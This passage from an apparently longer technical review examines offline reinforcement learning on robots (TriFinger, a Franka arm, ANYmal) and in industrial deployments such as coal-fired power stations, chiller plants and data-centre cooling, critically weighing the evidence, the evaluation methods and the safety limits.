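| Push, expert | 95 / 92 | 83 / 74 | 94 / 87 | 92 / 80 | 88 / 75 | 3 / 54 |
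| Push, half-expert | 95 / 92 | 71 / 66 | 79 / 78 | 79 / 76 | 70 / 70 | 5 / 48 |
| Push, weak and expert | 53 / 51 | 53 / 48 | 88 / 84 | 83 / 69 | 66 / 68 | 17 / 14 |
| Push, mixed | 76 / 49 | 53 / 29 | 9 / 30 | 84 / 61 | 69 / 66 | 2 / 2 |
| Lift, expert | 87 / 66 | 80 / 28 | 84 / 54 | 84 / 31 | 80 / 48 | 1 / 0 |
| Lift, half-expert | 88 / 68 | 67 / 25 | 75 / 37 | 82 / 36 | 75 / 30 | 0 / 1 |
| Lift, weak and expert | 50 / 40 | 47 / 9 | 69 / 29 | 54 / 12 | 64 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
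| Lift, mixed | 68 / 42 | 1 / 0 | 20 / 18 | 32 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Offline learning did well at pushing. When trained on a mix of weak and expert data, CRR succeeded in 84 percent of robot trials, although only 51 percent of the recorded episodes had succeeded. Cloning, which copies the weak episodes too, succeeded in 48 percent. Lifting was much harder, and on the robots no method matched the average success rate of its training data on any lifting dataset.

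Adding weak data to the half-expert data also had opposite effects on the two tasks. On the robots, CRR's pushing success rose from 78 to 84 percent, but its lifting success fell from 37 to 29 percent. AWAC's lifting success fell from 36 to 12 percent. Recording stumbles to prepare a policy for faults may therefore reduce its ordinary performance, at least on a delicate task.

CQL failed at lifting in every case, even after Gürtler and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings. But when trained on expert data, it was the only method that pushed better on real robots than in simulation. They suggest this is because the randomness of the real robots made the data more varied.

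### Why the gap is larger on the robots

CRR's lifting success with expert data was 84 percent in the simulator and 54 percent on the robots. This isn't a failure of transfer, because each policy ran on the system that had supplied its data. Part of the difference comes from the task, since the expert itself fell from 87 to 66 percent. Dividing each method's success rate by the expert's removes that part:

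| Lifting, expert data | Simulator | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | 97% | 82% |
| IQL | 92% | 73% |
| AWAC | 97% | 47% |
| Cloning | 92% | 42% |

In the simulator, all four methods nearly matched the expert, but on the robots two of them achieved less than half the expert's success rate. A simulator-only benchmark would have ranked AWAC and CRR equally.

Gürtler and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination. They measured the noise on the real robots, added up to twice as much to the simulator, recorded new datasets at each level and trained on those. Success declined only slowly, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The simulator already included the delays, which left the physics of contact. They think the likely causes are complicated interactions between the fingertips and the cube, and bending in the soft fingertips and the arms, which the simulator doesn't model well. This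 is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also note that the observations don't include the cube's velocity, so a policy with memory might do better.

In the same study, tuning in a simulator did not reliably improve performance on the real robots. The lifting results above use settings that the researchers chose on a simulated dataset. With weak and expert data, these settings raised IQL's success rate from 24 to 64 percent in the simulator but only from 11 to 15 percent on the robots. With expert data, CRR succeeded slightly more often on the robots with its default settings (57 percent) than with the tuned ones (54 percent).

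### An unfamiliar robot and an expert from a simulator

Gürtler and colleagues also ran policies on a TriFinger robot that had contributed no data. CRR succeeded in 91 percent of pushing trials and 64 percent of lifting trials, compared with 87 and 57 percent on the usual robots. The other methods' results were also within normal variation. The researchers conclude that data from six robots covers enough of the differences between individual machines. The result is encouraging for anyone with a fleet of identical robots, but the shift was small because the seventh robot had the same design and belonged to the same well-maintained cluster.

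The expert policies faced a larger shift because they had learned entirely in simulation. Their lifting success was 87 percent in the second simulator and 66 percent on the robots, with no further training. The 66 percent overstates how well the approach typically works, because results varied a lot between training runs and the researchers tested 20 seeds on the robots and kept the best.

Even so, in both tasks this simulator-trained expert did better on the robots than every policy that learned from recordings. Levine and colleagues had argued that simulator training is popular partly because offline methods fall short, and that many projects wouldn't need to build an accurate simulator if learning from recordings worked well enough. The TriFinger results fit that argument, although a policy that mostly imitates an expert can succeed at most about as often as the expert does.

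The experts learned online, so their transfer is weak evidence about offline learning from simulated recordings. The H2O+ trial on a wheeled robot is more relevant, but the policy that succeeded there also learned from real driving data.

### Safe data from a robot arm

Benchmark datasets often come from half-trained policies, which few people would run on an expensive arm. For *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), Zhou, Ke and colleagues therefore wrote a careful script for each of four tasks and recorded about 3,000 mostly successful attempts on a Franka arm. The tasks were reaching a position, sliding a heavy glass lid across a table, lifting the lid, and picking it up and placing it on a chopping board.

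They compared behavior cloning with IQL, AWAC and MOReL, a model-based method. Each policy had 12 test runs, and the best-performing ones had 36 across three seeds. A run's score is the highest reward it reached, and the maximum for most tasks is about 1.

| Task | Script that made the data | Cloning | Best offline RL method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.925 (AWAC) | Above 0.1 |
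| Slide | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.767 (IQL) | 0.001 |
| Lift | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.880 (IQL) | 0.041 |
| Pick and place | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.750 (MOReL) | 0.016 |

IQL beat cloning on two tasks but lost to it on the hardest one. The comparison slightly favours offline reinforcement learning, because it sets the best of three offline methods against cloning alone. As with lifting on TriFinger, no learned policy reached the average score of the controller that generated its data.

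Three further experiments changed the conditions. In the mildest, the researchers removed every sliding episode in which the lid started in the centre of the table, then tested there. AWAC scored 0.830 and IQL 0.811, about the same as with the full data, while cloning fell from 0.791 to 0.764. The difference is small, and the data covered the regions on either side of the missing one well.

In the next experiment, policies trained on fixed goals had to follow a moving one, so the lid had to trace circles, squares and digits. Cloning got stuck on the circle, the square and the figure 8, while the offline reinforcement learning methods mostly completed the curves. The paper shows the traces but gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

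Reusing data from other tasks made the largest difference. MOReL's lifting score rose from 0.678 to 0.896 when it also learned from sliding and pick-and-place data. IQL scored 0.842 at pick-and-place after training on only sliding and lifting, compared with 0.601 after training on pick-and-place itself. The researchers noticed that the sliding data had taught IQL to grasp the lid more reliably. Cloning got worse with the extra data, and its lifting score fell from 0.823 to 0.609, probably because the other methods can recalculate the rewards for the new task, while cloning copies a sliding motion even when the task is to lift.

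More data didn't always help, though. Adding pick-and-place episodes to sliding and lifting data lowered AWAC's lifting score from 0.899 to 0.728. IQL trained only on sliding scored 0.258 at lifting.

These experiments are good evidence that estimated values help a policy reuse recordings for a new purpose. But the experiments don't test changed physics, because the arm, lid and table stayed the same.

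### Scooping and pouring unfamiliar materials

Zhou, Dean and colleagues (2023) set up a shared benchmark, TOTO, in *Train Offline, Test Online*. Other laboratories can send in policies to be tested on the same kind of arm. The policies receive camera images and have to scoop material from a bowl or pour it into a cup. The training data contains 1,895 scooping and 1,003 pouring episodes. A person controlled the arm in nearly all of the pouring episodes and 41 percent of the scooping episodes. The rest came from policies trained by behavior cloning and from replays with added noise.

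Every test used two containers and one material that weren't in the data (mixed nuts for scooping and wrapped sweets for pouring). The container was at a familiar position in half of the trials and at a new one in the other half. Each method had 36 trials per task.

| Method | Scooping success | Pouring success |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| VINN | 63.9% | 47.2% |
| IQL | 47.2% | 38.9% |
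| Decision Transformer | 27.8% | 0% |

VINN, another imitation method, finds the most similar recorded image and copies the actions that followed it. Decision Transformer, an offline reinforcement learning method, predicts actions from the recent history and a target return. Both imitation methods did better than both offline reinforcement learning methods, the opposite of the sliding and lifting results above.

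IQL's lower score, however, may come more from how it chose actions than from its training rule. Cloning and VINN planned 50 actions at a time, which the researchers had found worked better for cloning than choosing each action separately. IQL chose one action at a time from the current image. In the scooping task, the spoon is above the bowl both before and after the scoop, so a single image may not show what to do next. The comparison is also uneven because cloning learned only from successful episodes.

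The other problem is the small number of training runs. The researchers trained cloning with three seeds, IQL with two and Decision Transformer with one, then tested the same policies repeatedly to reach 36 trials. The pouring score of zero might therefore result from one bad training run.

The policies did worse at new positions, to varying degrees. VINN did best of all at the familiar positions but struggled at new ones because it could only replay stored movements. No method was also tested with familiar objects, so the trials don't show how much the new objects mattered. For example, one policy scooped mixed nuts 83 percent of the time, but it's unknown whether it would have done better with the training materials.

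### A walking robot trained inside a learned model

Testing policies learned offline is more dangerous on legged robots because the robots can fall. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, without a physics simulator. They trained a neural network to predict the robot's next state from the last 32 states and commands, with five output heads that form an ensemble. They then trained the policy on 100-step rollouts generated by this model. As in MOPO, they subtracted a penalty from each reward, here λ times the disagreement among the five predictions. The main difference from MOPO is that the model is designed to stay accurate over longer rollouts.

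For the hardware trial, the robot collected about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) while an existing controller followed random speed commands inside a safe area. The learned policy then controlled the same robot as it walked. The researchers believe this was the first walking policy to be learned with a model, entirely from offline data, and run on hardware. They provide a video of the run but no success rate or number of trials, so the evidence shows that the method can work but not how often.

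They also varied λ, which sets the strength of pessimism, as few robot studies do. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the world model but collided or couldn't walk when tested on what the paper calls "real" dynamics, which may mean a physics simulator. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. It walked well at λ = 1. Pessimism was necessary, but the useful range was narrow, and finding it required testing each policy outside the model.

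Li, Krause and Hutter explain that an hour of real data was enough largely because it contained no falls or collisions. The model only had to be accurate for ordinary walking, and the penalty kept the policy close to that. This may also be a weakness, because such data has no examples of recovering when a worn joint or a slippery floor upsets the robot's gait.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, an independent audit carried out only in simulation, Singh (2026) examined this world model more closely. The ensemble's disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But it was far too small, and only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 percent in a well-calibrated model. A penalty based on this estimate can still work, because λ rescales it. But an engineer can't use the estimate to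 judge how wrong the model is likely to be, which may be one reason λ has to be chosen so carefully.

Singh also trained policies inside different versions of the model and tested them in a separate physics simulation. He fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from that simulation, and all 18 predicted its physics better than the original over both one step and eight. But 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked. Models trained from scratch never produced a walking policy, though Singh had less than 0.2 percent of the original amount of training data. A learned model's accuracy on recordings, like a policy's error on held-out data, is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot will walk. The audit covers one gait on flat ground and uses a physics model that Singh built by hand, so the failure rates may not carry over to the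 real ANYmal.

### Few trials and hidden failures

TOTO ran only 18 trials for each group of positions, which leaves wide margins of error. A policy that succeeds in 12 of 18 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 84 percent. Only differences as large as the one between cloning and IQL are clear with so few trials, and even those reflect the particular trained policies more than the methods used to train them. TriFinger's results are much better evidence because they come from 180 or 240 trials over five seeds.

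Safety measures also remove some of the conditions that would test robustness. TriFinger's arena has a high barrier that keeps the cube within reach. The experts had trouble retrieving the cube when it was beside the barrier, so the researchers made the fingers push it away between episodes. They also cleaned the robots before recording each dataset, and an automatic check switched off any robot that developed a fault. These are sensible laboratory practices, but a deployed policy may have to cope with dust and faulty joints.

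A safety limit can even determine which algorithm looks usable. Zhou, Ke and colleagues tested each method with two kinds of command, absolute joint positions and small changes from the current positions. Six combinations of method, task and settings caused violent crashes, and all six used offline reinforcement learning with absolute positions. The paper records these crashes only as scores below zero. There were no such crashes with small changes, which prevent the arm from jumping to a distant posture whatever the policy has learned. A table with results for only the better kind of command would not have shown this risk.

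None of these trials tested different strengths of pessimism under a deliberate physical change, such as the weakened motors that Ayabe and colleagues simulated. The λ experiment on ANYmal weakened the penalty but didn't change the robot. Comparisons with cloning, the most conservative method here, don't show what happens without pessimism.

Such an experiment would be practical on a robot like TriFinger. Distinguishing a 70 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 90 trials per policy. Testing four strengths of pessimism, each with normal and weakened motors, would therefore take 720 lifting trials, or six hours of robot time plus resets. The trials would have to cover several training seeds, because results on this robot vary so much between seeds. The same experiment would be far riskier on a walking robot, because the least pessimistic policies are the most likely to fall.

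## Deployments in industrial plants and data centres

Industrial trials can't be repeated under the same conditions the way laboratory trials can. At a power station, for example, the weather, coal and electricity demand change from day to day, so trials there need other methods of comparison. The results are usually less certain, but they show how policies perform on ageing equipment and in runs that can last for weeks.

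Offline learning suits industry because plants already have operating records, often covering years. Experiments are risky, since a bad command can damage a boiler or overheat a server room. Mobile networks have a similar problem because a learner sometimes has to explore poor actions that may degrade the service, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation* (2024). Good simulators are also scarce, partly because sensors can't capture everything that happens inside a boiler.

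The logs are long but often cover only a narrow range of settings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied in the data. A model trained on these logs often predicted energy use from the state alone, without using the action. Its predictions matched the logs well but were useless for choosing a setting. The researchers detected this by checking whether the predictions changed sensibly in response to small changes in the settings, such as half a degree Fahrenheit in the chilled-water temperature.

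Plants also change after their logs are recorded. Load and weather vary by the hour, but a policy can read them from its sensors, and a year of logs covers most of their range. Fouling is harder to handle. A chiller loses efficiency over months or years as scale, biofilm and dirt build up, then recovers at once when someone cleans it. Its temperature sensors also drift, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. In the terms used for the walker, fouling is a dynamics shift and sensor drift is an observation perturbation, and a plant can easily have both.

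### Coal-fired power stations

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends settings for coal-fired generating units. It learns from one or two years of logs, which contain one to two million records at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. The researchers left out older data because the equipment had since changed. They condensed more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls into 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. A separate Q-function estimates how much the policy will violate limits on load, pressure and temperature, and training keeps this estimate below a threshold.

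A learned simulator incorporates domain knowledge in its structure. Its neural network has three blocks, which model coal grinding, combustion and steam circulation, and information passes between them in the order these stages occur in the plant.

The policy trains on real records and on simulated steps that pass through two filters:

1. The algorithm adds small random errors to the simulator's input and measures how much the output varies. If it varies too much, the algorithm discards the step.
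2. A second network estimates how common the state and action are in the logs. If they are rare, the algorithm keeps the step but reduces its reward.

The reduced reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa \max(l - p,\, 0)}$$

where *p* is the estimated log density of the data at that point, *l* is a threshold and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, the value in the paper's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. Like other forms of pessimism, this gives no penalty to a common setting on a newly fouled boiler.

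The policy recommends values for the boiler, and human operators make the adjustments. A screen in the control room shows the recommended values next to the current ones, in red or yellow where they differ substantially.

Zhan and colleagues tested the system by comparing each unit before and after the operators began to follow its recommendations. The tests lasted between one and about two hours. Across six tests at two stations, the maximum gain in efficiency over the starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. They estimate that a gain of half a point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

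The evidence for these gains is fairly weak. Nobody ran a parallel unit under the old control, and the results have no error bars. Reporting the maximum also favours the system. If an unchanged boiler's measured efficiency fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would average about 0.23 points above the mean. Operators may also have paid closer attention during a test. However, other measurements moved in the right direction. In the test with the largest gain, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, which suggests that less heat was escaping. Noise in the efficiency reading alone wouldn't cause that, although a change in the coal might. The figures come from JD Technology, which supplied the system to the power stations.

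### Cooling a data centre

A later study with the same lead author, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), removed the human operator from the loop. Its policy controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, setting each unit's fan speed and cold-water valve opening every five minutes. The training data covered 20 months for Room A (about 180,000 records) and 15 months for Room B (about 140,000). Both datasets are far smaller than a typical D4RL dataset, even though the system has around 100 state and action variables.

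Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10 percent slower cuts its power use by 27 percent. The reward penalises fan power, cold water use and warm air in the cold aisles, which supply air to the servers and have a temperature limit of 25°C.

The researchers built two kinds of physical knowledge into a model of the room. A graph connects each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units, so the network doesn't have to discover the layout from the data. The model also predicts each step in both directions. A forward network predicts how the state will change, a reverse network starts from the result and predicts the change back, and training penalises any mismatch. The researchers call this time-reversal symmetry. (Heat doesn't flow backwards in a real server room, but the penalty only requires the two networks to agree.)

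The policy trains like TD3+BC, with an extra penalty on actions for which the forward and reverse predictions differ. This penalty wouldn't detect a fouled cooling coil, because both networks learned from data recorded with a clean coil and could make the same wrong prediction.

The researchers tuned only one setting, the weight on estimated value. Raising it within a reasonable range, which makes the policy less conservative, improved energy savings somewhat. This is a rare field observation about the strength of pessimism, but it concerns efficiency under ordinary conditions, not robustness.

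The existing controllers were PID controllers, which adjust each unit in response to the difference between its local reading and the target. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers'.

| Controller and dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4 | 6.0 |
| Policy on four units, 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7 | 5.2 |
| Policy on six units, 23–29 September | 3.6 | 5.1 |
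| Policy on all units, late October to mid-November | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The paper reports that the air-cooling units used 14 to 21 percent less energy, with no breach of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation. In Room A, the units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts, while the servers drew over 550 kilowatts.

The May comparison is the most convincing in the table because its periods were only days apart and had similar server loads. The 21 percent figure compares a full 24 hours in November with seven and a half daytime hours in May, so the season and time of day could account for some of it. The researchers also compared the hours just before and after the policy took over all the units. The energy ratio fell clearly in both rooms, while the incoming water temperature and the water pump speed stayed stable. These readings suggest that the policy wasn't simply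 shifting work to the chillers, although they don't measure the chillers' energy use.

In a longer test on four units in Room B, the policy ran for 14 days and PID control ran for the next 14. The policy used proportionally less energy than PID control at every level of server load. The results have no confidence intervals, and several of the authors work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the study.

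### Comparing controllers when conditions never repeat

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, made a more careful live comparison. They tested their policy at a university and at a commercial building with shops and flats, for three months each:

1. They alternated daily between the policy and the old controller. This gave both similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller got every day of the week within a fortnight.
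2. They discarded the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller.
3. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load.
4. They compared energy use within each group, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

A made-up example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose the old controller uses 100 kilowatts in mild hours and 200 in hot ones, and the new one uses 90 and 190. If 40 percent of the old controller's hours are hot and 60 percent of the new one's are, the old controller averages 140 kilowatts and the new one 150. The new controller's average is 7 percent higher, even though it uses 10 kilowatts less in both mild and hot hours.

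The companies reported measured savings of 9 and 13 percent. Savings were largest in cool weather with light loads. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to its maximum, which left the policy fewer choices. The trials took place mostly during transitions between seasons, so savings over a whole year might differ.

The savings at one site grew during the trial. The researchers suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may all have contributed, but their design can't separate these causes. The policy also wasn't purely offline, because they retrained it daily on new data and it sometimes took exploratory actions to make that data more informative.

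Sorting can't remove every difference. It can even hide part of a controller's effect if the controller influences the variable used for sorting. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, provide a clear case from an occupied house in Indiana. Their learned controller first imitated a month of logs from the house's heat pump, then updated itself daily for a month. They compared it with ordinary thermostat control and with model predictive control, which uses a fixed model of the house to plan ahead. These are the energy savings relative to the thermostat, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

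| Adjustment | Learned controller | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) |
| Difference between indoors and outdoors | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) |

The learned controller kept the house at 18.3°C on average, compared with 19.9°C under the thermostat. More than half of the apparent saving came from heating the house less, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Adjusting only for outdoor temperature counts this reduced heating as a saving, whereas adjusting for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature leaves only the gain from running the equipment more efficiently. The learned controller ran two winters after the thermostat data were collected, so changes in the house or the household could have affected either estimate of the saving.

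Comparing controllers on units that run in parallel avoids differences in weather, but the units have to be independent. In one test in Room B, the policy controlled one cooling unit and PID controlled another while the load on a server rack dropped and then rose sharply. The policy adjusted its unit's fan and valve, while the PID unit's fan speed stayed the same. But both units cooled the same room, so if one works harder, the air near the other gets cooler and the other needs to do less cooling. Their separate energy use therefore doesn't show how much energy the room would use if either controller ran all of its cooling.

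Another option is to record what the old controller would have done at each moment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) includes a chart comparing the policy's airflow setting with the original controller's over the same week. Meta trained the policy in a physics simulator, starting from historical observations. It reports that the policy reduced fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average at one pilot region, but says little about how it calculated these averages. In this kind of comparison, both controllers face the same weather, but the old one is responding to temperatures that the new one produced. If the new controller has let the room warm up, the old one will set a higher airflow than it would have needed if it had been running all along.

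### The policy and the system around it

All of these policies worked inside a larger system that limited the harm they could do. At the power stations, operators could ignore a bad recommendation. In the chiller plants, the policy had to obey 59 limits on its actions and avoid predicted violations of 24 limits on sensor readings. The building's management system then checked each command and could change it. The house had a minimum temperature setting of 17°C.

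The data centre introduced its policy gradually, first on four units in each room, with PID still running the others. The software also averaged each command with the previous four. If the policy raised a fan from 50 to 70 percent, the fan received 54, 58, 62, 66 and then 70 percent over 20 minutes. The averaging protects the equipment from erratic commands, but it is itself an action perturbation and delays the response to an emergency.

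A good safety record therefore reflects the whole system, not just the policy. If a policy selects 15°C and the software sends 17°C instead, the log shows a safe temperature even though the policy made a bad decision. To judge the policy, an engineer would need to know how often the limits, the operators or the backup controller intervened, and what the policy had selected each time. The DeepThermal paper doesn't report how often operators rejected the system's recommendations.

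Pessimism doesn't replace these limits, because an action that is common in the logs can still overheat a room. The data-centre researchers also built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could safely try other methods for six hours at each of three loads. The cold-aisle limit in this room was stricter, at 22°C. CQL used little energy but exceeded the limit, while the new policy stayed within it throughout.

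Retraining makes it even harder to tell how robust a policy is. Both systems that Zhan's teams developed allow for retraining every few months because equipment and operating conditions change. Once the logs include data from a fouled boiler, a new policy can learn how that boiler behaves. Good results over several years would show that retraining keeps up with slow changes, but not how well any one policy copes with a change before the next update.

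Even daily retraining can lag behind a sudden change. The chiller plants produced about 300 records a day. One day after someone cleaned a heat exchanger, records from the new conditions would make up only about 3 percent of a month's data, and less of a longer dataset.

Updates can also make a policy worse. In the house, communication and measurement failures interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a command never reaches the thermostat but the software records it as executed, the learner trains on a false transition. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the record. Ayabe and colleagues' altered datasets contained the same kind of false transition.

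The house controller's model drifted far enough to make at least one absurd prediction, that sunshine cools the house. The researchers attribute the drift to uninformative data and to mismatches between the planned and actual heating. The model's simple physical structure still kept the controller's behaviour reasonable, which supports building in domain knowledge even when the fitted values are wrong.

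### Missing results

Successful deployments are probably more likely to be published than failed ones. Companies have little reason to describe a trial they abandoned, and a plant manager who sees a policy behaving badly will switch it off before it produces a publishable result. Zhan and colleagues tested DeepThermal at four power stations but give detailed results for two. Mulayim and colleagues are unusually open about their failures, and report that their original algorithm was unworkable in the house and needed major changes. They found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in homes. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, also concludes that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

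Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Even if the hours were independent, zero temperature violations in 2,000 hours would be consistent with a true rate of about one violation every 670 hours, or about 13 a year in a room that runs continuously. Hours with similar weather and load aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Little is known about how well engineers can screen policies before deployment. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends using historical data to estimate a new controller's performance, because testing it on a plant is risky. The data-centre team did this, and also inspected the policies' proposed commands before giving them control. But fitted Q evaluation ranked walker policies very badly in the NeoRL tests, and the data-centre paper doesn't compare its estimates with the savings that followed.

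The largest gap is that none of these trials froze a policy, waited for the equipment to change substantially, and then measured how much performance the policy had lost. Luo and colleagues also didn't test which parts of their system mattered, because each version would have needed a long run under varied conditions.

After routine maintenance such as cleaning a heat exchanger, a plant could rotate daily among the old policy, a retrained one and the original controller, with the same safety limits on all three. Comparing the two learned policies would show how much retraining helped, and comparing the old policy with the original controller would show whether the old policy was still worth using.
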